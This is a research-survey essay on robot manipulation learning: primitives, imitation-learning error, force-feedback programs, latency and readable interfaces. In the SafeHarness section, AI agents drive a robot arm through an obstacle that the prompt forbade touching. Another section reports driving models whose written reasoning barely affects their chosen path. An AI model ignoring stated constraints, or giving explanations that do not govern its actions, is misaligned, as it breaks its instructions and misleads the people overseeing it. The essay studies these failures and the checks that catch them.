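Suppose that putting the mug on the shelf takes 1,000 motor commands, or five calls to primitives. A robot that learns by reinforcement learning has to succeed by chance before it can learn from a success. If one random call in ten is the right one, five random calls in a row succeed once in 100,000 attempts. A sequence of 1,000 random commands would succeed as often only if each command had a 98.9% chance of being acceptable. Random commands mostly make the arm twitch. *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning via Parameterized Action Primitives* (Dalal, Pathak and Salakhutdinov, 2021) notes that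 random joint movements will rarely if ever touch the object.

Even with primitives, random search is hard, because each call also needs arguments, such as where to grasp. If random arguments work one time in ten, the robot succeeds once in 10 billion attempts. A reward after each stage helps far more. If the robot learns at once whether a call was right, and can start again from that point, it needs about 100 attempts for each of the five calls, or 500 in total. So some of the apparent benefit of primitives may come from the extra rewards.

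In imitation learning too, the loss from copying errors can grow with the square of the horizon, as *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations its teacher visited, its extra loss over T decisions is at most T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that a learner that can't recover from its first mistake loses every remaining step. The extra loss can't exceed T, since there are only T steps to lose.

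| What the policy chooses | Decisions (T) | Error rate (ε) | Most steps lost | Share of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor commands | 1,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 10% |
| Motor commands | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% |
| Primitive calls | 5 | 0.01% | 0.0025 | 0.05% |
| Primitive calls | 5 | 2% | 0.5 | 10% |

Choosing the right primitive with the right arguments is harder than choosing the next small movement, so comparing only the rows with equal error rates would be unfair. It is fairer to compare a policy that gets one primitive call in 50 wrong with one that gets one movement command in 10,000 wrong, since both have the same worst case.

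This worst case assumes that the robot never recovers. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger, a method that teaches recovery. The learned policy controls the robot, the expert labels each situation the robot reaches with the correct action, and the team retrains the policy on everything collected so far. The bound then becomes uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches and u is the loss from one mistake if the expert took over straight afterwards. With u = 5, 1,000 commands and an error rate of 0.01%, the bound is half a lost command instead of 100. However, the expert has to stay available during training.

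Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain copying can do better than the old bound even without that expert. They trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability. The number of demonstrations needed then grows in proportion to the horizon, or need not grow if the score for the whole task stays on a fixed scale regardless of the task's length. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not widen as the task got longer. Their result assumes that the family of policies contains the expert, that one policy serves for every step, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Human demonstrators vary, and Foster and colleagues show that with such experts the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with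 the square of the horizon.

Robot arms have a further problem because their commands are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for simple policies, copying errors can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the system being controlled looks harmless. Predicting several commands at once, known as action chunking, reduces this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) attributes the improvement to stability, since chunks stop small errors from feeding back into the next decision. Adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording also helps, because the data then show how the expert corrects small errors. With chunks of eight, the robot makes 125 decisions for 1,000 commands without anyone writing a primitive, but it can't react in the middle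 of a chunk.

Reinforcement learning from recorded data follows the same pattern. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports that shorter horizons made this training scale better on four hard benchmark tasks. One of its methods was a learned two-level policy. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges those gains but shows that optimising short segments can miss the best behaviour for the whole task. For example, the easiest way to grasp the mug might put the fingers where the shelf will block them.

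### What experiments with primitives found

In October 2021, Dalal and colleagues tested the exploration argument directly with a method called RAPS. They wrote a small library of movements, such as lift, push and grasp from above, and trained a policy to pick a movement and fill in its arguments from the camera image. They compared it with a policy that issued raw commands, on 50 simulated tasks that gave a reward only for complete success. After three days of training, RAPS had solved or made progress on 43 tasks, compared with 21 for the raw policy. In a simulated kitchen, RAPS learned to open a hinged cabinet with all three learning algorithms tested, and the raw policy learned it with none of them. With one of the algorithms, though, the raw policy was better at flipping a light switch (86% against 67%).

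How much data RAPS saved depends on whether it is counted in calls or in low-level steps. Each call runs for 100 to 300 low-level steps, so five calls can mean over 1,000 steps of robot movement. In the kitchen, the gap between the methods was smaller when counted in low-level steps, though RAPS still did better on every task. On a real arm, each attempt ran 32 times faster with RAPS because the network had to process far fewer images. RAPS therefore reduced decisions and computing more than it reduced movement. Dalal and colleagues also note the drawback that a movement can't be interrupted once it has begun.

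MAPLE, the system in Nasiriany, Liu and Zhu's *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks* (2021), combines single low-level commands with primitives for reaching, grasping, pushing and releasing, each only a handful of lines of code. Across eight simulated tasks it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 19% using only the low-level commands and 79% using only the primitives. Nearly all of the 11-point gap between MAPLE and the primitives alone could come from one task, inserting a peg into a hole, since each task is worth 12.5 points of the average. With both available, the policy used primitives to pick up the peg and line it up, then switched to low-level commands to insert it.

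In a follow-up test, Nasiriany and colleagues found a five-fold saving from reuse. A robot that had learned to put a can in a bin kept the same order of primitive calls for a loaf of bread and learned only the new arguments. But MAPLE also depended on exact object positions, rewards for partial progress, and a bonus for using a primitive near a relevant object. It failed on the can task when the team removed the bonus, the reaching primitive, or the grasping primitive.

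The most recent comparison, *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* by Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), trained the parts instead of scripting them. A simulated arm had to lift a cube 10 cm. One version learned reaching, grasping and lifting separately, starting each skill from states in which the previous one had just succeeded. The other learned the whole task as a single policy. The team trained each version 15 times from different random starting points.

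| | Training steps | Average success | Standard deviation | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three skills | 195,000 | 85.8% | 10.3 points | 66.7% |
| Single policy | 292,000 | 91.4% | 25.3 points | 0% |

The chain needed a third fewer steps than the single policy. The single policy's average leaves out one run that hadn't reached the required success rate after a million steps. Including that run raises the average to about 339,000 steps and the saving to 42%. If one run scored zero in the success rates, the other 14 must have averaged about 98%, so the single policy usually beat the chain by 12 points but occasionally learned nothing. A team that can train twice and keep the better policy should probably prefer the single policy.

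The stopping rule also favoured the chain in the number of training steps. Training for each skill ended once the skill succeeded at least 95% of the time in three consecutive tests. Three 95% success rates multiply to about 86%, almost exactly what the chain achieved. The single policy apparently had to reach 95% on the entire task, so the chain may have used fewer steps partly because its overall target was lower, and more training might have closed the gap. The chain also had its own rewards, restrictions on its movements, and a scripted routine that closed the gripper and began the lift. Nouri and colleagues say they did not match these between the two versions, so the 97,000 steps can't be credited to the division into skills alone.

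Their navigation test is even harder to interpret. Two skills, one for walking to a spot and one for crossing a doorway, reached the goal in 55.5% of attempts on unseen floor plans after about 100,000 training steps. A single policy reached it in 2% after 500,000 steps. But a person had written the two skills' route through each floor plan, and finding a route was most of what the single policy had failed to learn.

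Reusing trained skills is better evidence for structure. Nouri and colleagues froze the three lifting skills and trained one new skill for placing, and the robot then stacked cubes 71.6% of the time. Without the frozen skills, it would have had to learn to reach, grasp and lift again.

### Where the saving runs out

Hand-built structure usually reduces the data needed but raises the lowest failure rate that more data can achieve. In a simple hypothetical model, a structured arm fails on 8% + 20/n of attempts after n demonstrations, and an end-to-end policy fails on 400/n. The 8% represents attempts on mugs the structure can't describe.

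With 1,000 demonstrations, the structured arm fails 10% of the time and the end-to-end policy 40%. At 4,750 they fail equally often. With 20,000, the structured arm still fails 8.1% of the time and the end-to-end policy only 2%. MAPLE without its low-level commands also had a floor on its failure rate that more training could not lower, because its four remaining primitives could not insert a peg. So did the version of Levine's robot that passed on only a position, which never got the block into the shape-sorting cube. To lower the floor, a team has to notice what the library lacks and add it, as *Impedance Primitive-augmented Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (2025) does by adding control of the arm's stiffness to MAPLE.

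If pretraining on other tasks cuts the 400 in the model to 20, the end-to-end policy does better than the hand-built structure at every n. But pretraining takes data too. If a task would otherwise need 100 hours of robot data instead of the one hour that GEN-1 needs, GEN-1's 500,000 hours of pretraining break even after roughly 5,000 tasks. A company that only sorts parcels would never reach that number by itself, but it can now rent or download a model whose cost thousands of other users share. This makes Goldberg's 100,000-year gap less of an obstacle for any single buyer.

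The number of demonstrations needed for a new task has fallen considerably, although the available results come from very different tests. Peng, Amarsaikhan and Soltani (2026) give a good example of training without a large pretrained model in *ROBOCODE*. They used 579 to 1,018 successful demonstrations for each of five simulated tasks, such as pushing or stacking a cube, and gave their policies the objects' exact positions. Their method averaged 75.6% success, compared with 68.8% for a standard policy that predicts chunks of commands and 41.6% for a much larger diffusion policy.

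Generalist's pretrained models needed far fewer demonstrations. GEN-1 used one hour of robot data per task, which would hold at most 120 demonstrations of 30 seconds each. GEN-1.5 used five minutes, which would hold about 60 demonstrations of five seconds each. Generalist chose the tasks and published the success rates itself, so a buyer with an awkward task will probably need more data.

Peng and colleagues also show that structure doesn't have to be written by hand. Their system first learns 32 short movement patterns from the demonstrations of all five tasks together. It then freezes the patterns and trains a small network of about 90,000 weights for each task to blend them into movements. The patterns are reused across tasks, as hand-written primitives would be, but no engineer has to decide in advance what they are.

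For a team that starts from a pretrained policy, the easiest remaining hand-built structure to add may be a scripted second attempt like the mug arm's, which could raise GEN-1.5's success rate from 83% to about 97% at best.

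## Which low-level skills are hard to script and which are hard to learn

A scripted second attempt is easy to write because the program only has to check whether the gripper is empty. Scripting the finger movements that would make the first attempt work is much harder. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could program a computer to play draughts as well as an adult, but could not give a machine the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is recent.

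Some movements are easy to program, such as moving a gripper to a point in empty space. As a rough guide, engineers can often script a skill if they can write down its physics. If they can simulate it without much computation, they can train a policy on millions of attempts without breaking anything. When they can do neither, they have to work with real objects, by recording demonstrations or by trial and error.

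| Skill | Can engineers write down the physics? | Can they simulate it cheaply? | What tends to work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | yes, it is only geometry | yes | scripts |
| Walking | mostly | yes | policies trained in simulation |
| Inserting a plug | yes, but friction and exact positions are unknown | partly | programs tuned on the real robot |
| Folding cloth | only roughly | not accurately | learning from demonstrations |

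### Reaching, walking and folding

An arm that reaches through empty space touches nothing, so its program needs only geometry. For a flat arm with two joints, an upper arm of length a and a forearm of length b, the elbow angle θ that reaches a point (x, y) satisfies

cos θ = (x² + y² − a² − b²) / 2ab.

Suppose a two-joint arm has an upper link of 0.4 m and a forearm of 0.3 m, and the target is 0.5 m straight ahead. By the law of cosines, the elbow bends 90 degrees and the shoulder turns about 37 degrees the other way. Arms with six or seven joints need a numerical solver, and a planner to steer them around obstacles, but none of this requires collecting data.

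Walking adds contact with the ground. A foot can push on the floor but can't pull on it, so a robot that accelerates too hard tips over the edge of its own sole. The classic scripted method tracks the zero-moment point, the point on the ground where the floor's push exactly balances the robot's tendency to tip. For a body at constant height h, horizontal position x and acceleration a, this point is at

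p = x − (h/g)·a,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h = 0.9 m and a = 1 m/s², p lies about 9 cm behind the body. If the heel reaches back only 7 cm, the foot starts to tip, so the program has to accelerate more gently.

According to Brooks (2025), in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, this rule is more than 50 years old, and companies that build humanoids seem to have added reinforcement learning on top of it. Learning works well for walking because a simulator only has to model stiff limbs and a few contacts with hard ground. The reward is also simple (move forward, stay up), and a simulated fall does no damage. Real falls are still dangerous. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a walking full-size humanoid.

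Cloth is much harder to describe than a rigid object. A mug's pose takes six numbers, but a towel modelled as a 50-by-50 grid of points takes 7,500, and a camera sees only the top layer. The friction between layers also varies with the fabric. A script would need rules for every way a towel can crumple. In Google DeepMind's 2025 tests, code generated by Gemini Robotics-ER, a model built to reason about physical space, scored 0% at folding a dress.

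Folding cloth is hard to script because cloth can take so many shapes, but it is fairly easy to learn from demonstrations. Brooks quotes his colleague, the roboticist Benjie Holson, on why it is easy to learn. Folding a towel takes little force, a simple pinch is enough, the camera can see whether the pinch has worked, and errors of 1 to 3 cm do no harm.

However, the skill a policy learns can be narrow. *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 30 simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. Six were end-to-end policies fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task and level, and three were language models that chose one arm movement at a time. The policy X-VLA folded the cloth in 64% of its attempts, and the language models never did. X-VLA succeeded 97 times out of 100 at the easy level, which required a rectangular fold, and 94 at the hard level, which required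 a hexagonal one. At the medium level, which required a diagonal fold, it succeeded once. It had apparently learned a motion that suited two of the folds.

### The missing sense of touch

Lighting a match leaves less room for error than folding a towel. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, drops matches, and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip.

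Brooks uses this to argue against training humanoids on video of human hands, which was the plan at Tesla and the robot maker Figure in 2025. He points out that the great successes of end-to-end learning began with input already processed by methods people had designed. Speech recognisers, for example, usually receive sound cut into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep speech intelligible. Touch has no comparable methods, because nobody has built a standard way to record, store or play it back. He concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

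The videos are weaker evidence than they look. The woman did light the match, and she had learned to do it with working fingertips. A robot that learned without touch might find another method. One of Brooks's readers raised a similar objection, citing a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that someone without touch can't reach into a bag and recognise objects they can't see. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company builds warehouse robots on wheels and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are coming.

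Whether a robot needs human-like touch depends on the job. Generalist's GEN-1 succeeds at packing phones 99% of the time, which suggests that some factory tasks need less fingertip sensing than lighting a match does. Other tasks may need only a crude sense of force, which many robot arms already get from a sensor at the wrist.

### Programs that respond to force

Most robot arms hold their position like a stiff spring, pushing back with a force F = K·Δ, where K is the stiffness and Δ is the distance between the arm's actual and commanded positions. If K is 5,000 newtons per metre and a table is 4 mm higher than the camera estimated, the arm presses on it with 20 newtons, enough to jam a peg or crack something fragile. At 500 newtons per metre, the same error produces only 2 newtons, but a 5-newton load would push the softer arm 1 cm off course, compared with 1 mm for the stiffer one.

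A program does better if it can choose the robot's stiffness for each part of a task. GenCHiP (2024) let a language model do this. Adjustable stiffness and estimates of the objects' poses together improved the generated programs more than threefold on precise contact tasks from one benchmark, and fourfold on another.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *FORCA* and let the model write the whole response to force. Their agent, which used Claude Fable 5, wrote programs that read a force sensor at the wrist of a real robot arm. After each attempt, it compared the recorded forces with the camera images and revised the code. It had no demonstrations or simulator, and at most 20 attempts and four hours per task. The team also ran the same agent without force data for comparison.

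| Task | With force | Without force |
|---|---|---|
| Open a transparent drawer | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Turn a door handle and open the door | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Wipe a line off a vase that a person is moving | 93% of the line removed | 21% |
| Peel a strip from a hand-held cucumber | 81% of the strip peeled | 37% |

On the first two tasks, the programs mostly used touch to correct the camera's errors. The arm tapped the door or the drawer knob, noted where it made contact, and adjusted its grasp. On the drawer, this cut the average error in the gripper's angle from 9.6 to 1.0 degrees. The drawer was transparent, which is unusually hard for a depth camera, so the improvement would probably be smaller with an opaque one.

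The cucumber needed continuous correction. A simple version of such a controller sets the blade's speed towards the surface to

v = k·(F* − F),

where F* is the target force and F the measured one. With k at 5 mm/s per newton and a target of 6 newtons, a reading of 4 newtons moves the blade inwards at 10 mm/s. The program repeats the calculation 100 times a second, so each correction is about 0.1 mm. After earlier strips came out with gaps, the agent found that the force had dropped at exactly those places, and it added a rule that stops the blade's forward motion until contact returns.

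The door handle took 17 attempts and about 3 hours 40 minutes, most of it spent waiting for the model. At first, pressing the handle turned it without releasing the latch. From the recorded forces, the agent worked out that the latch released at 61 to 65 degrees and the handle hit its end stop at about 75. On the sixteenth attempt, the program wrongly treated resistance at 50 degrees as the end stop and pulled while the door was still latched. The agent then changed the program to ignore any end stop detected before 65 degrees and to pull only after the force had dropped.

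Brooks suggests that people handle objects in a similar way, following a plan while touch adjusts how they carry it out. FORCA's programs show how well this can work with one crude sensor. They don't show that this sensor would be enough for a match, because it sits at the wrist and doesn't detect which finger is touching what. Each result also comes from only ten trials of one finished program.

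### When the model avoids the hard part

Better programs can sometimes avoid a difficult contact. In one simulated task that Lu and colleagues used to test ASPIRE, the robot has to put a book under a shelf, but the gap is too low for a hand holding the book upright. A person tilts the book and slides it in. With Claude Opus 4.6, the robot kept hold of the book, got stuck above the cabinet and never succeeded. With Opus 5.5, it knocked the book flat without grasping it and pushed it under, which worked 68% of the time.

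The same change of model raised ASPIRE's success rate at fitting a nut over a peg from 9% to 100%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99%. These results are from simulation, where contact is simpler than in the real world.

Simulated practice helps with some contact tasks more than others. RAX, the system in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), has an agent explore simulated scenes before it submits a final program. According to Li and colleagues, its success rate at plugging in a charger rose from 26% after four practice runs to 94% after eight, but its score for hanging up mugs stayed between 33 and 39% however much it practised. Progress on real arms can be very slow. At a test station described by Li and colleagues, agents needed about 1.5 hours to get a first success at storing blocks and 45 hours on a task called Push T. After 240 hours, no program that ran without the model's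 help had plugged in an Ethernet cable.

Some skills can't be assembled from the available primitives. Lu and colleagues say that if a task needs sensing or control that ASPIRE's primitives don't offer, the agent has to make do with the primitives it has or wait for people to add more. Another system, ELEVATE, lets the agent train a new skill instead. In Li and colleagues' tests on a four-legged robot with an arm, Claude Opus 5.5's programs kept failing because the robot couldn't reach far enough. Claude then wrote a reward and a sequence of practice tasks, and trained a new whole-body controller in simulation that the program could call like any other primitive.

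Five of the seven tasks needed more reach than the robot's original controller allowed. ELEVATE succeeded at least 98.4% of the time on those five, while agents limited to a fixed set of controllers failed, though ELEVATE and those agents didn't have the same amount of computing. On a real robot, ELEVATE succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on one task and 16 of 20 on another. It scripts the order of the steps and learns the whole-body movement, the kind of skill that simulators handle well.

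### The scripted controller under an end-to-end policy

End-to-end policies depend on hand-written control too. Levine's PR2 network sent torques straight to the motors, but this is now rare. As Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, explain, learning torques directly takes too many examples. Most policies output target positions, and a conventional controller turns these into motor commands. A common version computes the torque at each joint as

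τ = K·(q* − q) − D·v,

where q* is the target angle from the policy, q the current angle, v the joint's speed, and D a damping constant that stops the arm from oscillating. Engineers choose K and D, and so decide how hard the arm pushes when a target lies slightly inside a table.

Someone also has to decide whether the policy outputs a position or a movement, and whether that output describes the gripper or the joints. Feng and colleagues compared these formats in more than 13,000 trials on real arms. The table gives the average scores of one type of policy on four tasks, such as picking up a cup and passing a cube from one arm to the other. This type of policy is a network that turns random noise into a movement step by step.

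| Output of the policy | 100 demonstrations | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper position | 61.4 | 72.0 | 80.4 |
| Gripper movement | 70.1 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| Joint angles | 64.4 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Joint movement | 77.2 | 90.8 | 93.5 |

With 100 demonstrations, changing only the format raised the average score from 61 to 77. Touching the cup without lifting it earned half marks, so these scores are not pure success rates. The best format scored higher with 100 demonstrations than the worst did with 250.

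Movements are probably easier to learn because the network only has to work out how far to go from where the arm is now. With joint outputs, the robot also doesn't have to calculate joint angles from a gripper position during the task, which can go wrong when the arm is nearly straight. But gripper outputs tended to do better when Feng and colleagues trained on two different kinds of arm or started from a pretrained policy, because "move 2 cm left" means the same thing on both arms.

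How movement commands are defined also affects how well a learned policy performs. The policies in this study predict 60 commands at a time. If each command is relative to the one before it and every command is off by 0.1 mm in the same direction, the last one is off by 6 mm. If all 60 are relative to the arm's position at the start, the last one is off by only 0.1 mm. Policies using the second definition did more than 10% better on average. An engineer chooses the definition before training, and the policy can't change it.

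### How quickly a robot has to react

A mug that slips from a gripper one metre above the floor lands in 0.45 seconds. In *Mind2Act World*, one call to a language model took 11.0 seconds with GPT-6 Astra, 27.8 with Gemini-4-Argon and 35.6 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The six end-to-end policies took between 0.08 and 0.49 seconds.

The scores don't reflect this difference, because the simulator pauses while a model computes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of its attempts to press a button soon after it lit up. At the hard level, the robot had 2.6 seconds to press it, but the model's calls on such physical tasks averaged 9.2 seconds, so on a real robot it would have missed nearly every time. The best end-to-end policy on this task succeeded only 37% of the time, but its calls took 0.17 seconds, so it should keep most of that success rate in real time.

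Fast calls don't guarantee fast reactions. An end-to-end policy usually carries out several predicted commands before it processes another image. In Feng's study, the policies that output movements executed 30 commands at 30 per second, so they didn't respond to new images for a full second, by which time the mug would have hit the floor. FORCA's controller would have read the force sensor about 45 times before the mug landed. Its model was as slow as the others, taking 4 to 10 minutes to revise a program, but it finished before the arm moved.

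The agents in *Mind2Act World* could not write their own control loops, because they could only request one complete movement at a time. GPT-6 Astra was the best system overall, yet it failed every attempt at five tasks that require continuous control during contact. One task is to carry loose balls on a tray while keeping each ball inside a marked circle, and the model failed all 30 attempts while lifting the tray. In another, it knocked over dominoes in 21 of 30 attempts while placing them. No end-to-end policy completed either task. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of feedback between observations in both kinds of system. We can therefore conclude little from these results about agents that can write their own control loops.

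Huang and colleagues recorded their training demonstrations with hand-written controllers, which completed all 30 tasks, including the tray and the dominoes. The team kept only successful recordings, so the controllers' failure rate is unknown. The controllers also had access to the simulator's exact record of every object, which no real robot has. The movements for these tasks could be scripted, but a real arm would have to locate each ball and domino from cameras and any sense of touch it had, quickly enough to correct its grip.

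## What readable interfaces reveal and what they lose

If an arm spills the balls off its tray, an engineer wants to know whether the cameras misplaced a ball or the controller reacted too slowly. When one module passes ball positions to another, the engineer can compare the logged positions with the video. An end-to-end policy leaves only images and motor commands to inspect. Readable interfaces discard information, as Elluswamy and others object, but they can let engineers locate a fault, test a part alone, enforce a rule and explain a decision. People often call all of these "interpretability", but an interface can provide some of them without the others.

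### Locating a fault and testing one part

ASPIRE's trouble with a radio on a table shows how logging calls can help locate a fault. The video alone didn't show whether the robot had failed at seeing, navigating or grasping. Lu and colleagues logged every call, and the log recorded a good position for the radio, then repeated planning errors. The errors occurred because the destination was about 20 cm from the table's edge. The agent therefore changed only the direction of approach and left the vision prompt and grasping code alone.

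The value of such logs is hard to quantify. According to Li and colleagues, ASPIRE's rise from 14% to 62% success came from the logging software and the library of saved notes together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either.

Testing a part alone takes few trials. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained VLAs to perform separate household skills in BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated set of long chores such as making popcorn. Each test of a skill started from the simulator state in which a human demonstrator had begun it. Picking up an object worked in 28 of 29 tests (96.5%), opening a door in 7 of 7, and moving to an object in 27 of 35. With 29 tests, the true rate for picking up could still be as low as 82%, but these results are enough to suggest that navigation probably needs work before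 grasping does. Thirty attempts at whole chores revealed much less about the individual skills, because hardly any reached the final goal.

### Enforcing a rule

*SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gave program-writing agents 32 simulated tasks, each with an obstacle. In one, the robot had to put orange juice in a basket without touching a wine bottle. The prompt forbade touching the obstacle, and the agent mentioned the bottle in its reasoning, but it often drove the arm straight through the bottle anyway, partly because it replayed skills learned in scenes without obstacles.

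The remedy was to make the route readable and check it:

1. A segmentation network draws boxes around the target and the obstacle.
2. The language model proposes a route as a list of waypoints.
3. A check outside the language model rejects any route that comes within 12 cm of the obstacle or passes less than 5 cm above it, and the model has to propose another.
4. If the obstacle stands right beside the target, the harness picks a grasp on the far side or turns the gripper.

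An obstacle counted as disturbed if it moved by more than 1 mm at any point.

| System | Obstacle undisturbed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, an end-to-end policy | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| AEGIS, which adds a filter to π0.5's commands | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra with skills but no checks | 34.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra with SafeHarness | 91.9% | 81.2% |

Comparing SafeHarness with π0.5 exaggerates the value of the interface, since nobody had trained π0.5 to avoid obstacles. SafeHarness's agent without the checks is a fairer comparison, and it left the obstacle undisturbed in 34.4% of attempts. AEGIS enforces the rule without a readable plan. It edits each motor command to keep the arm away from the obstacle, but it can't suggest a different route. It completed 46% of two-part chores, compared with 54% for π0.5 alone. SafeHarness rejects a bad route before the arm moves, so the model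 can still find another. Waymo checks its trajectories at the same stage.

On a real arm with GPT-5.5, the obstacles stayed in place in 82.5% of 40 trials with SafeHarness and in 45% without it.

A rule of this kind doesn't depend on the model describing its waypoints accurately, because the arm follows the waypoints that passed the check. The exception is about the last 3 cm, where a frozen VLA does the grasping and the harness sets only its starting position and angle.

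### One number carrying more than its label

Explaining a decision is harder. In the scripted mug arm, the grasping code's only information about the mug's position is the six numbers of the pose, so a wrong pose can fully explain a wrong grasp. Training can break this connection, and researchers have studied how this happens in a simple kind of network, the concept bottleneck model.

As *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes it, such a network has two halves. One half predicts features that people have named, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray. The other uses only those predictions to grade the arthritis. A doctor can read the features and correct one that looks wrong. There are three ways to train the network:

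- In independent training, the second half learns from the true features.
- In sequential training, the second half learns from the finished first half's predictions.
- In joint training, both halves learn at once, with the loss L = L_grade + λ·L_features.

The joint loss has the same form as the loss for a driving network with a readable branch. All three methods were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

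Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested whether the interface carried only the named features. Using about 36,000 knee X-rays, they narrowed the interface to one feature at a time, for ten features, and compared each result with a predictor trained on the feature's true value. If the interface carried only the feature, no network should do much better than that predictor. The table gives the typical error in the arthritis grade (root mean square error).

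| Training | One feature, average of ten | All ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True feature values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained networks did almost as well with one feature as with ten. A number labelled as one symptom also carried information about the rest of the knee, so a doctor who read it as that symptom alone would misunderstand the grade.

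Leaks can also occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network to score each remaining image on two features, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The right answer was always no, so the scores should have been useless for any other task. But a second network, given only those scores, classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do this because the scores were continuous, and the small differences between them depended on the shape of the digit.

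In another of their tests, joint training exploited such differences almost perfectly. The data had three independent yes-or-no features, and the question was whether at least two were "yes". The network had one number for each of only two features. Knowing two features settles the answer when they agree, which happens half the time. Otherwise, the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. That limits the AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, to 0.875. The jointly trained network reached 0.999. Each of its two numbers also predicted the missing feature, with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

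Rounding the scores to yes or no reduces the extra information they can carry, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no features can capture a surprising amount about an image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures this leakage by shuffling the feature labels among the training images and retraining the network. If the network predicts classes from the meaning of its features, its accuracy should fall to chance, or 10% with ten classes. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while another design, whose last layer reads continuous values, leaked strongly.

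A car could have the same problem if its perception and planner were trained together. For example, the third decimal place of a pedestrian's distance might come to indicate a wet road. The car might drive better, but a safety checker that read the number only as a distance would miss the warning.

### Reasons that don't steer the car

A driving model can also display a reason that has little effect on what it does. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this with four models that write out their reasoning before producing a path. They edited the text, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and left the camera images unchanged. They then subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

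For AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path only about 3% as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about five times the effect of changing its meaning. These models seem to need some text in the right place, almost regardless of what it means. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to meaning, but the largest effect was only 19%.

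Another test compared the direction each model stated with the side on which its path ended. AutoVLA matched in 187 of 202 cases, Alpamayo-1.5 in 71 of 155, and the earlier Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, so the two Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The test may miss some matches when movements are small, because a car that nudges left on a road that curves right still ends up on the right. But bends in the road should largely average out over 155 cases, and the median endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths differed by only 1 cm.

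AutoVLA's text and path usually agreed, yet changing the text hardly changed the path, so a match between explanation and action doesn't show that the explanation influenced the action. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, gives a plausible cause: some networks produce both from the same visual features, so the text doesn't have to influence the path.

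The text can still help engineers find perception faults. When Manalu and colleagues erased a key object from the images, such as a stopped truck, the models' new reasoning no longer mentioned it. But the paths didn't always follow the new reasoning. The text can therefore be evidence of what the model detected, but it is not a reliable account of why the model steered as it did.

### Skills that don't fit together

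Rui and colleagues' skills also had readable interfaces. A language-model agent called them one by one, with arguments such as "pick up the can", and a vision-language model checked each result from the robot's cameras. Although the skills did well individually, they completed an average of only 19.5% of the steps in ten chores, each attempted three times.

Some loss is unavoidable when steps have to succeed in sequence. Tested separately, the skills worked 86.5% of the time overall. If every step in a chore succeeded at that rate, and each attempt ended at the first failure, the robot would complete about 45% of the steps on average. It completed far fewer, even though the agent could retry.

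The likely reason is that each skill had learned to start from the tidy positions in human demonstrations, but the previous skill left the robot somewhere else. For example, a navigation skill might stop where the can is visible but out of reach. "Moved to the can" is then true, but the next skill can't start. Opening a door can also move the next object out of view.

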